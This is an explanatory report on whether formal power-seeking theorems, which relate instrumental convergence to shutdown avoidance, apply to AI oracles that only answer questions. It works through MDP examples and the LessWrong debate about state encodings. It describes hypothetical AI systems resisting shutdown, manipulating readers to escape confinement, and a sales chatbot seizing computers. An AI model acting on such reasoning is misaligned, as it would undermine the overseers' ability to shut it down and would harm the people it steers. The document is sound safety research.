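# Whether formal power-seeking theorems apply to AI systems that only give answers

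## What is being asked?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. For example, a machine for playing chess and a machine for curing malaria would both get further if they kept running and had more computing power. If the claim holds for advanced AI systems, a system with a harmless purpose could still have a reason to resist shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the claim a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions (rules that give each outcome a score) make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

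The agents in those proofs move through an environment by acting on it. In many uses of AI, a person instead types a question and reads the text the system returns. An answer-only system is one whose only actions are texts that people read, with no software that carries them out. Researchers have proposed building such systems because the restriction seems to remove the danger. Whether the theorems still apply to them depends on details that the older, informal arguments leave open.

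### Why unrelated goals might call for the same steps

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. These include tendencies to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His best-known example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the paper, he reasoned that the robot can't play any more games once it is turned off. Any action that lets someone turn it off therefore scores very low by its own standard, so it will try to prevent being turned off.

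Omohundro says it does not matter what the goal is, or whether the system is built from neural networks or theorem provers. But he assumes that the system chooses actions in the world by how likely they are to achieve its goal, and that it can model their later effects at least a little. An ordinary chess engine does not meet that description, however well it plays, because it searches over legal moves and has no model of its own power supply.

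Omohundro argues from economics that advanced systems would meet this condition. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel, and other agents can exploit it. A self-improving system would have a reason to remove such flaws, and in the limit it would behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less convinced of this step, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it loses little by being somewhat incoherent and may save effort.

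Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also gave the convergence claim its standard wording. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining any of several things raises the chance that an agent's goal will be realized, "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. The first claim is about what is useful, and the second is about what agents will do. Bostrom links the two through intelligence, because an agent that is better at reasoning from ends to means is more likely to notice what would help.

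Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can often make success more likely by being around later to act. The argument applies only to goals that extend into the future, and Bostrom says the other convergent values also depend on the agent's circumstances and the effort required. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that can't easily gather resources may not find it worth trying. He also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, since they do it to avoid trouble.

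Some of the goals in this literature are purely intellectual. Bostrom imagines a system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, and argues that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate threats to itself. Turner and colleagues recall a similar thought from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the planet into computing hardware. In both stories, the machine does harm because it can build things and take things. One might therefore propose building a system without that ability.

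### The proposal to build a system that only answers

An AI system that only answers questions is usually called an oracle, a name that GreaterWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Oracle AI* credits to Bostrom. He sketched an early version in *Re: Passive AI* (2005), an email to a mailing list on the future of AI. The idea appealed to him because the machine's goal looked easier to write down than the goal of remaking the world according to humanity's values. The machine would find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using specified circuits and information sources, and print ten pages. People could ask it for cancer drugs or for advice on building more ambitious AI safely. Bostrom wrote that he had no settled opinion on the idea, and he saw that whoever asked the questions would hold a very powerful position.

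The main objection appears in the same email, where Bostrom quotes another list member, Michael Wilson. Wilson wrote that asking an oracle for a plan allows it to optimise reality as far as it can "by using you as intermediary". Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, added that good answers are a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a machine that finds them must already be searching hard, and that the goal of answering gives rise to subgoals such as acquiring information and improving its own code. He also doubted that such a machine could be safely confined, since "human beings are not secure systems" and a clever enough machine might persuade people to let it out. One commenter on the essay argued that an oracle does have an actuator, the part of a machine that moves things, because its advice serves that purpose.

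The fullest early treatment of the proposal is Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They define an Oracle AI as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and they discuss methods of controlling it, such as physical confinement, as well as the psychological weaknesses of the people who talk to it. They conclude that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous.

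The GreaterWrong entry distinguishes between oracles that work out what people ought to do (advisers), oracles that answer specific questions (question-answerers), and oracles that give probabilities for future data (predictors). All of them are answer-only as long as people read the output and nothing else acts on it.

### How an answer changes the world

*Thinking inside the box* defines an Oracle AI as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The exception matters because answering is a way of acting. There is no point in asking a question unless the answer leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done.

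*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes, 2023) gives the example of investors who trust an oracle and ask it where the stock market is heading. They buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, which moves prices in the direction it forecast. Either forecast would come true, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the oracle will give, and the choice moves a great deal of money.

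The oracle's forecast moves the market whether or not the oracle chose it for that effect. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-aware" if it considers the effects of its own prediction when choosing it, and "consequence-blind" if it does not. The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom concern systems that select actions by their consequences, so they do not cover a system merely because its answers have consequences. But a mathematical model, which the theorems require, can treat these answers as actions.

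### An adviser who may lose the reader

Turner and colleagues use a model called a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Anything in the past that still matters, such as what a person remembers of earlier advice, must therefore be part of the present state.

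Take an adviser, the AI system, and a reader with a sick apple tree. At the start the reader has just asked what to do, and the adviser can give one of two answers. It can refer the reader to a nursery across town, in which case the reader leaves and never returns. Or it can describe a treatment, in which case the reader comes back a month later, puzzled, with the tree half better. A further answer then makes the reader a regular, who goes on asking questions indefinitely, though the adviser can still send the reader to the nursery at any point. That makes four states: *asking*, *puzzled*, *regular* and *gone*. (With a real reader the steps would be matters of probability. The theorems allow for that, but certainty keeps the arithmetic easy.)

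*Gone* is a terminal state, which a system can't leave whatever it does. For a robot, the natural example is being switched off. For an adviser whose only contact with the world is a reader, losing the reader is nearly the same, because nothing it wrote afterwards would have any effect.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, here an answer for every condition the reader may be in. A reward function R gives each state a number, and those numbers are what the policy is judged by. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much later rewards count. If a policy leads through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its value is

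R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this sum. Where chance plays a part, the sum is an expected value.

Suppose *gone* is worth 0.6 at every step, *puzzled* 0.3 and *regular* 0.9. The reward for *asking* is the same whichever answer the adviser gives, so we can leave it out and count from the state that follows the answer. Referral yields 0.6 at every step, for a total of 0.6/(1 − γ). Treatment yields 0.3 once and then 0.9 at every later step, for a total of 0.3 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.1, referral is worth more (about 0.67 against 0.40), so a short-sighted adviser does best to send the reader away. At γ = 0.9, treatment is worth more (8.4 against 6), so a far-sighted adviser does best to accept a puzzled month for the later reward. The two are equal at γ = 0.5.

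The goal of Omohundro's chess robot is to win games, so being off is worth nothing to it. In an MDP like this one, the terminal state has a reward like any other state, and that reward can be high. Swapping the rewards of *gone* and *regular*, so that *gone* is worth 0.9, makes referral optimal for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. An adviser meant to get people off their screens and over to the nursery might have such a reward function.

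So the formalism by itself does not favour keeping the reader. Turner and colleagues ask whether, if the same rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, most of the resulting reward functions favour the action that keeps more options open. Their measure of how much a state leaves open, POWER, is roughly the optimal value obtainable from that state, averaged over many reward functions. They hoped to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected advanced systems to seek power and others who thought this expectation came from picturing machines as people.

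### Text that people read and text that software runs

An AI system is answer-only when every effect of its output depends on a person's decision. Suppose a system writes an instruction to delete every log file more than a month old. If the text appears on an administrator's screen, the administrator may follow it, ignore it or ask why, so the system is answer-only. If the same text from the same system goes to a program that executes commands, the program deletes the files without waiting for a person to decide, so the system is not answer-only.

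This definition is stricter than some versions of the oracle. Bostrom's 2005 sketch let the machine consult sources of information while it worked. If it chooses its own queries and software carries them out, some of its text takes effect without a reader. The definition also fits awkwardly when an administrator pastes every command the oracle gives into a computer without reading it, because the administrator formally counts as a reader but contributes almost no judgement.

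In 2026, developers offer the leading language models both as answer-only systems and as agents. A model in a plain chat window with its tools turned off is answer-only. The industry calls the same model an agent when it is connected to software that runs its code, browses the web, sends messages or edits a company's files, and much current commercial and research use is agentic. This report is about answer-only use, such as forecasts, written advice, explanations, and code that a programmer reads before deciding whether to run it.

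For those uses, do most reward functions still make it optimal to keep options open, which for the adviser would mean keeping the reader? The proofs hold under conditions that are harder to check when the system's outputs are text. One condition is what the reward function can distinguish. The adviser's rewards depended only on the reader's condition. If they could also depend on the wording of every answer, "most" would be counted over a different set of reward functions. Another is how far ahead the system looks, which decided the result in the example. The result also depends on how many outcomes the answers can reach, and on whether readers' responses make one branch of the diagram match another, as the symmetry in the proofs requires. Even where the theorems don't apply, an adviser might still gain by steering its reader. The theorems also describe optimal policies, and the policy a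 language model learns in training may not be optimal.

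## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Turner and colleagues hold the rules of an environment fixed and study how the optimal action changes with the reward function. Suppose that everything an agent could do after going left has a counterpart among the things it could do after going right, and that going right also offers something extra. They prove that, for any choice of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards make going right optimal as make going left optimal. The agent only has to act optimally; it doesn't need an instinct for survival or any other human-like trait.

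### Options as lists of visits

The theorems compare what an agent can do in two situations by describing each course of events with a state visit distribution. This is a list of how much time the agent spends in each state, with later visits counting for less. If the agent starts in state s and follows policy π, the entry for state x is the sum, over all time steps t, of γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in x at step t.

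Suppose γ = 0.9 in the example of the adviser and the reader with the sick apple tree. If the adviser refers the reader to the nursery, the list is 1 for *asking* and 9 for *gone* (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). If it recommends the treatment and then keeps the reader, the list is 1 for *asking*, 0.9 for *puzzled* and 8.1 for *regular*. Both lists add up to 10, or 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is always in some state. We get a policy's value by multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding up the results.

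The reward function is used only in that last multiplication. The lists depend on the environment and the discount rate, so we can compare the options at two states before choosing a reward function. F(s) denotes the set of all lists that the agent can produce from state s.

Some options are never strictly better than all the others. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two states gains nothing by alternating between them, since staying in the better one is at least as good. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" calls an option non-dominated if some reward function and discount rate make it strictly better than all the others, and writes F_nd(s) for the set of non-dominated options at state s.

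The running example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can go up, left or right. Up leads to a terminal state, which I'll call *off*.

Left leads through an entry state to a pair of states, P and Q. The agent can stay in P indefinitely, but from Q it has to go back to P. Right leads through another entry state to a different pair, X and Y, where the agent can stay in either state or move between them.

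### Measuring how much a state leaves open

The authors take power to mean the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is why POWER averages over many reward functions. With V*(s, γ) for the optimal value obtainable from s, their formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions R drawn from some distribution.

The definition subtracts R(s), the reward of the present state, because the agent receives it whatever it does next. Otherwise, a state with a high reward would look powerful even if the agent could do nothing there. The factor in front turns the sum of future rewards into a weighted average by dividing it by their total weight, γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Without this correction, *off* would look far more powerful at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9, because its average optimal value rises from 5 to 50,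 although the agent is equally stuck in both cases.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. At *off*, the agent gets the reward of *off* forever, which is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of *off* is 1/2. At X, it can settle in whichever of X and Y has the higher reward. The larger of two such draws is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of X is 2/3.

State P comes out in between. If P has the higher reward, the agent stays there. If Q does, the best it can do is to alternate, and it collects Q's reward only every other step. Either way its normalised value is the larger of the two rewards plus γ times P's reward, all divided by 1 + γ. On average this is

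(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which is about 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

Empowerment, a simpler measure proposed earlier, is the same for P and X. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. After any number of steps, an agent that starts in P can be in either P or Q, and an agent that starts in X can be in either X or Y, so the count is two in both cases. POWER differs between P and X because it depends on the whole path, and the agent can remain in Y but not in Q.

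POWER can also be no higher than the expected reward of the best state in the environment. An agent reaches this maximum if it can get to any state in one step and stay there. With independent uniform rewards and n states, the maximum is n/(n + 1), or 8/9 for the eight states here.

All these numbers depend on the distribution of reward functions. Suppose the only reward function under consideration gives 1 to *off* and 0 to everything else. Then *off* has a POWER of 1, and X, from which the agent can't get to *off*, has a POWER of 0. A more general claim that X leaves the agent more options than *off* requires a way to compare states that doesn't depend on a single distribution.

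### What "most reward functions" means

Their solution is to compare all the reassignments of a reward function's rewards among the states, which they call its orbit. For the adviser, take the rewards 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and again leave *asking* out. There are six ways to assign the three numbers:

| *gone* | *puzzled* | *regular* | Best answer at γ = 0.1 | Best answer at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
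| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | referral | referral |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | referral | referral |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | treatment | treatment |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | referral | treatment |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | treatment | treatment |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | treatment | treatment |

At γ = 0.1 the assignments split evenly, three against three. At γ = 0.9 treatment wins by four to two. (The full orbit also moves the reward of *asking*, which gives 24 assignments if all four rewards differ. They fall into four groups of six, and treatment wins or ties in each group.)

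Turner and colleagues say that one quantity is at least as large as another "for most" reward functions (written ≥most) if, in every orbit, at least as many members make the first strictly larger as make it strictly smaller. They compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one vote and ties are not counted.

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split is enough. The adviser's orbit at γ = 0.1 would satisfy the definition. The definition is strong in another respect, because it has to hold in every orbit, including that of the reward function a developer actually picks. But the developer can't tell from how an orbit splits which side that particular reward function is on.

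The same definition applies to distributions over reward functions, with a single reward function as a special case. If a distribution treats all states alike, as when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, then reassigning rewards among states doesn't change it, so its orbit has only one member. A result that holds for most distributions in each orbit must therefore hold for this one.

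### Why the larger set of options wins

The proofs rely on the idea of a copy. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first.

In the running example, suppose we swap P with X, Q with Y, and the left entry state with the right one. The left has four routes, because the agent can enter at P or Q and then either settle in P or keep alternating. The swap turns these into four of the six routes on the right. The other two both end with the agent settled in Y, and one of them, going straight to Y, is non-dominated. The right therefore contains a copy of the left's routes and an additional non-dominated route.

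Now suppose that some reward function makes left strictly better than right, and apply the same swap to its rewards. Four steps show that the new reward function makes right strictly better than left:

1. The best route on the right is now worth at least as much as the best route on the left was before, because the right contains a copy of every left route and the copies have taken over the old rewards.
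2. The best route on the left was, by assumption, worth more than the best route on the right.
3. The best route on the right was worth at least as much as any of the copies.
4. The left routes now have the rewards that those copies had, so the best of them is worth no more than the best route on the right was.

Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so no two reward functions can have the same partner. Whenever a reward function in the orbit makes left strictly better, its partner makes right strictly better. At least as many reward functions in the orbit therefore favor right as favor left.

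Right can win because some reward functions that make it optimal have partners that also make it optimal. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward function might assign 1 to Q, 0.6 to Y and 0 to every other state. Counting from the first visit to Q or Y, alternating between Q and P yields a discounted return of about 5.3, while staying in Y yields 6. After the swap, Y has a reward of 1 and Q has 0.6, which increases right's advantage.

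### The results that hold at any discount rate

Proposition 6.6 in the paper is about states. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

In words, a state with more options has at least as much POWER, for most distributions of reward functions. If s also has a non-dominated option that lies outside the copy, the reverse relation fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the running example, X beats P and P beats *off*. The paper warns, however, that the members of an orbit that rank P above *off* need not be the ones that rank X above P.

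Proposition 6.9 is about actions. Let a and a′ be two actions available at s, and suppose that the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′. Then two conclusions follow for every γ from 0 to 1, each with a condition of its own:

- For most distributions, a leads on average to at least as much POWER as a′. This requires that the agent can't return to s after taking a′.
- For most distributions, a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′. This requires that the only way to get from s to the states that follow a and a′ is to take one of those two actions at s, or an action with exactly the same effects.

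With P(s, a, γ) for the probability that a is optimal, the second conclusion reads

P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

If the reward function is known, that probability is 1 or 0. The paper gives the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately strictly reduces what the robot can do later, so optimal policies tend not to do it.

POWER and optimality need separate conclusions because an action that leads to a state with more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's small environments, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Yet with independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3. North leads to a wider choice, but for most reward functions it is a detour because the agent can get what it wants more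 directly.

The paper describes the symmetries behind these two propositions as hard to satisfy. For example, the adviser's referral immediately puts the reader into a lasting condition, while treatment begins with a puzzled month, which can't last. No swap of states can therefore turn the referral into a course of events that starts with treatment, so Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to the adviser's choice, even though treatment won or tied every vote in the table.

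### Average reward and the avoidance of shutdown

As γ approaches 1, temporary rewards such as the puzzled month stop mattering, and the agent's long-run average reward determines what is optimal. Turner and colleagues can then replace the visit lists with simpler recurrent state distributions, which record only the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in each state. There are six from the start of the running example: the agent can spend all its time in *off*, P, X or Y, split it evenly between P and Q, or split it evenly between X and Y.

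Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of such long-run outcomes, D and D′. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the outcomes in D and D′ share no states with any other non-dominated long-run outcome. Then

P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average)

where P(D, average) is the probability that some outcome in D gives the highest average reward. In other words, optimal agents tend to end up in the larger set. The match is much easier to find than in Proposition 6.9, because the journeys no longer have to correspond step by step.

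Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where an agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere else is at least as likely to be optimal as staying there. If it can reach two or more others, the reverse does not hold.

The corollary's implications for behaviour depend on whether the agent can leave the state. It implies that optimal robots tend not to end up idling forever in the middle of a room, though they may still pass through it. An agent can't leave a terminal state, so an agent that is to end up elsewhere must never enter one. Models of an agent's task often treat shutdown as a terminal state, and "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many such situations.

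"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. The paper keeps the rules of movement but discards the score, and it treats "game over" as a terminal state that displays the final position. In its example, going left means immediate death, and the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. As the reward function varies, staying alive tends to be optimal, although most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

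The adviser has only two lasting conditions to choose from, *gone* and *regular*. Swapping their rewards turns every reward assignment that favors keeping the reader into one that favors letting the reader go, so in the long run the assignments split evenly. At γ = 0.9, treatment is optimal in four of the six rows, but keeping the reader for good is optimal in only three. The difference is the third row, where the adviser recommends the treatment to get one good month with a puzzled reader and then refers the reader to the nursery. For keeping the reader to be optimal in a majority of rows, there would have to be more than two lasting conditions.

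### How large the majority is

The original theorems establish only that at least as many utility assignments favor the larger set of outcomes as favor the smaller one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) works out how many more must favor the larger set. The paper reduces Pac-Man to three final outcomes: death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a fruit gets it in the other four.

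The two-to-one majority comes from pairing each assignment that favours death with two others. Exchanging the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and exchanging those of death and the apple makes the apple best, so the two results always differ. In general, n suitable swaps guarantee n assignments that favour the larger set for each one that favours the smaller set.

Their definition says that a set B contains n copies of a set A if there are n such swaps, each of which turns A into a part of B and leaves the other copies where they are. When the swaps also leave the full set of available options unchanged, at least n times as many members of every orbit make B strictly better as make A strictly better. It follows that

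at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit weakly prefers B,

where "weakly" means that ties count in B's favour. This is the scaling law. For n = 1 it gives the earlier result of one half, and if going right offers 500 copies of what going left offers, the share is at least 500/501.

For the eight-state example, the original corollary guarantees that at least half of the reward functions in every orbit make it optimal, by average reward, to avoid *off*. Turner and Tadepalli raise this minimum to three-quarters, because the agent can also stay forever in P, X or Y, so the outcomes outside *off* contain three copies of it. With independent uniform rewards, the share is about 76 per cent, because alternating between P and Q is sometimes better than *off* when staying in P, X or Y is not. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full Pac-Man game, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate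 death optimal.

The same paper extends the argument beyond MDPs. It uses lotteries, which are lists giving the probability of each outcome. An outcome could be a state, a whole sequence of events, or the receipt of a physical item. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, just as the value of a visit list is a weighted sum. The pairing argument relies only on this calculation, so it works for any finite set of lotteries with the right copies.

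This makes the result apply much more widely, but someone also has to decide what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes record every action the agent took, for instance, the copies can differ a lot from those in an MDP with rewards on states.

### What the proofs leave open

The number of votes in an orbit doesn't measure how likely a real system is to have a certain kind of goal. The theorems give every rearrangement equal weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A developer who wants the adviser to send people to the nursery can choose one of the two rows in the table where *gone* has the highest reward, even though the other rows outnumber them. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That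 is a separate claim about how well designers can specify rewards, and the vote count isn't evidence for it.

The original theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, although most real tasks are only partly observable. The version for lotteries doesn't require an MDP, but Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply their general result to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

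The copies must also be exact. If one answer has a 0.7 probability of keeping the reader and a 0.3 probability of losing them, an answer with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 is not a copy of it, however similar the two look to the reader. Turner and colleagues say that irregular probabilities like these make the conditions hard to meet, and they leave options that are "almost similar" to future work.

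"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves results about optimal policies, but notes that in complicated environments even policies that outperform humans are rarely optimal. Its formal measure, POWER, also assumes perfect play. A person holding a blank lottery ticket has high POWER because some policy picks the winning numbers, although nobody would say that this person can win at will. Turner et al. expect their main conclusions to extend to imperfect agents, and a later paper, "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power," replaces optimality with the weaker condition that changing a system's parameters can redirect its choices.

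Having options is also different from taking them from other people. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but says there is not yet a formal understanding of when POWER-seeking has this effect. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), goes further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. The theorems lend this prediction some support if the world resembles the environments they cover, but they don't establish it. The original paper says explicitly that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

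All the conditions in these theorems are sufficient conditions. If they hold, the larger set of options is optimal at least as often as the smaller set in every orbit, but if the conditions fail, the theorems imply nothing about which set is optimal more often. The adviser's choice between referral and treatment doesn't satisfy Proposition 6.9, yet checking the six possible orderings of the rewards shows that treatment is optimal for at least half of every orbit at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. And if the developer happens to have chosen the last row of the table, the adviser does best to keep the reader, whatever the other rows contain. Showing that an environment lacks the required symmetry therefore doesn't show that a system in it is safe. To show that, one would have to work out what is optimal for the system's actual reward function.

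## What counts as a state when every action is a string?

We have to define the states before we can count reward functions. In the apple-tree example, the state was the reader's condition. But a language model in a chat window takes in the conversation so far and outputs the next message, so the full transcript of questions and answers is at least as reasonable a choice of state. The two choices can give different results for the same adviser and the same reader.

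### A tree with equal branches

Suppose the adviser has exactly three turns, with two possible answers at each. Its first answer is either "nursery", which makes the reader leave for good, or "home", to which the reader replies "ready". Each later answer is either "prune" or "spray". A reader who is still there follows the advice and reports "pruned" or "sprayed". If the reader has left, the adviser still writes "prune" or "spray" at each turn, and the log still records its answers.

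There are eight possible transcripts, four for each first answer. Transcripts never get shorter, and different series of answers never produce the same transcript. The graph of states is therefore a tree that splits in two at every turn, whether or not the reader is there.

Each transcript that begins with "nursery" can be paired with the one that begins with "home" and continues with the same two answers. Swapping the rewards within each pair, and within the matching pairs of unfinished transcripts, turns every reward function that makes "nursery" strictly better into one that makes "home" strictly better, and vice versa. Every orbit therefore contains as many reward functions that favor "nursery" as favor "home", and if rewards are independent and uniform, each first answer is optimal with probability 1/2.

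Losing the reader is no disadvantage in this count, because the reward functions can assign different rewards to the four transcripts that nobody read. If "nursery, spray, prune" has the highest reward, the adviser can produce it as easily without a reader as with one.

Comparing the POWER of the states leads to the same conclusion. Turner and colleagues assume a finite number of states, so let each finished transcript be a terminal state, and let γ approach 1. Before its first answer, the adviser can reach any of eight finished transcripts, so its POWER is 8/9, the average of the largest of eight uniform draws. After one answer it is 4/5, after two answers 2/3, and at the end 1/2. POWER falls with each answer, but at every turn the two possible answers lead to states with the same POWER. If the tree never ended, the tree of possible futures would have the same shape from every state, so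 every state would have the same POWER. These results hold whenever each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, even if that distribution isn't uniform.

### The blog that no one reads

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, "ofer", used trees of this kind to object that POWER in the theorems depends on arbitrary choices by whoever draws the state graph. For example, a student might write about every action in a blog that no one reads, and a modeller might count the blog as part of the state. The blog makes no difference to the student's life, but including it turns the state graph into a tree with equal branches, and the differences in POWER disappear.

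Turner had once accepted that the theorems rest on subjective modelling. In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (2021), a post that his own website carries as *MDPs are not subjective*, he took this back. His example is again Pac-Man, where death by ghost leads to a single "game over" state. A sceptic could ask why that state isn't really "5 googolplex" different states that happen to look the same to us. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.)

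Turner's answer starts from how engineers build such an agent. They choose what the policy takes in, such as camera images or game screens, and what it puts out, such as numbers from 1 to 10 that go to a set of motors. Once they fix these two encodings, the world determines the rest of the model, provided that what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it has just done. The claim about the 5 googolplex states is then a claim about the encoding, and for Pac-Man it is false. It also implies that someone could, at least in theory, write reward functions that tell all those deaths apart. Turner accepts that, if this were so, optimal policies would tend to run straight into the ghost, because death would offer far more possible endings than survival.

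Another commenter, whom Turner calls Adam, agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. In Adam's view, Turner had only moved the subjective choice earlier, to when somebody picks the encoding. If someone described Pac-Man with three states (the start, death by ghost, and living happily ever after), nothing would favour staying alive. Adam thought practice rules out both extremes, since an agent with three states would play badly and a state that includes an unread blog is needlessly complicated. The models in between might mostly lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking.

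Turner replied that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. He said that someone who wants a prediction should consider the actual environment, the encodings developers might plausibly use, and the goals they might plausibly set under each, and then apply the theorems. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but he did not claim that it would.

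How states are encoded can determine whether the theorems apply to an answer-only system. If the state is the transcript, as it is for a language model, it still matters whether the transcript keeps growing after the reader leaves. That depends on the chat software, not on the system's intelligence or goals.

### A chatbot that sells things

ofer raised this very point in the comments under Turner's post. The comment began with a concession. Where an agent can lose its ability to influence the environment, ofer agreed, POWER will generally go along with keeping that ability, and the state graph is never a tree with equal branches. But not every real problem is like that. Take a chatbot that does the work of a salesperson, with the text written so far by both sides as its state. Does that text include messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window? If it does,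 POWER is constant.

Turner agreed and saw nothing wrong with the result. He wrote that the encoding determines which reward functions anyone can express, and that the theory ought to reflect this. In a text-only world where the conversation never stops, no step is common to most goals.

ofer found this hard to accept for a sufficiently capable chatbot, which might manipulate the customer, gain control over resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner answered that nothing is more capable than an optimal policy, so more capability can't bring back the missing tendency. He suspected that ofer had moved from a model of the conversation to a model of the world around it, in which there are resources to gain and people who might shut the chatbot down. That would be a different MDP. If saying strange things can get the chatbot switched off, the branches are no longer equal, and POWER will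 differ between states.

So ofer described the second model explicitly. The state lists the position of every atom in a world like the Earth, and the transition rule follows the laws of physics, except that at each step the text the agent has chosen appears somewhere by magic. ofer left the agent's own computer out of this world to avoid having to specify what happens when somebody unplugs it. A string can affect the customers, banks and governments in this world. But if the arrangement of the atoms always reveals which strings have appeared so far, the state graph is again a tree with equal branches.

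Turner replied that this Earth is equivalent to a row of empty slots, which the agent fills one string at a time. The two models are isomorphic, meaning that one turns into the other if we rename the states, and renaming states can't change what most reward functions favour. If most reward functions favoured taking over this Earth, they would also have to favour certain strings in the row of slots, which is absurd. Nothing that happens on this Earth can widen or narrow the agent's choice of what to write next, so the agent, in Turner's words, "can't gain or lose power, just freely steer through different trajectories".

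ofer had a particular reward function in mind, the amount of money the customer pays over a long period. If some string would make the customer start a process that seizes most of the world's computers in order to secure the payments, then an optimal policy will use that string or do at least as well without it. Turner said that this is true of any string whatever, and that a claim about one reward function is not a claim about most of them. ofer replied that the claim had never been about most of them. Reward functions drawn at random seemed to ofer the wrong thing to study, since developers are far more likely to build systems with simple goals.

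Turner is right that the count over all reward functions depends only on the shape of the graph, however many banks and governments the states describe. But the count includes reward functions that give unrelated numbers to two worlds that differ by one atom. The example also assumes that the agent's channel is absolutely safe. A real chatbot runs on a computer in the same world as its customers, and some of the things it could write would lead people to disconnect it.

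### The action logger and the security camera

To argue that something must be wrong with Turner's conclusion, ofer generalized the blog example. An "action logger", which records everything the agent does and has no other effect, could be added to any environment in which most reward functions favour staying switched on. Every sequence of actions would then end in a different state, so the graph would become a tree with equal branches, provided that the agent always has the same number of actions. Turner's conclusion would therefore imply that merely adding the logger eliminates instrumental convergence.

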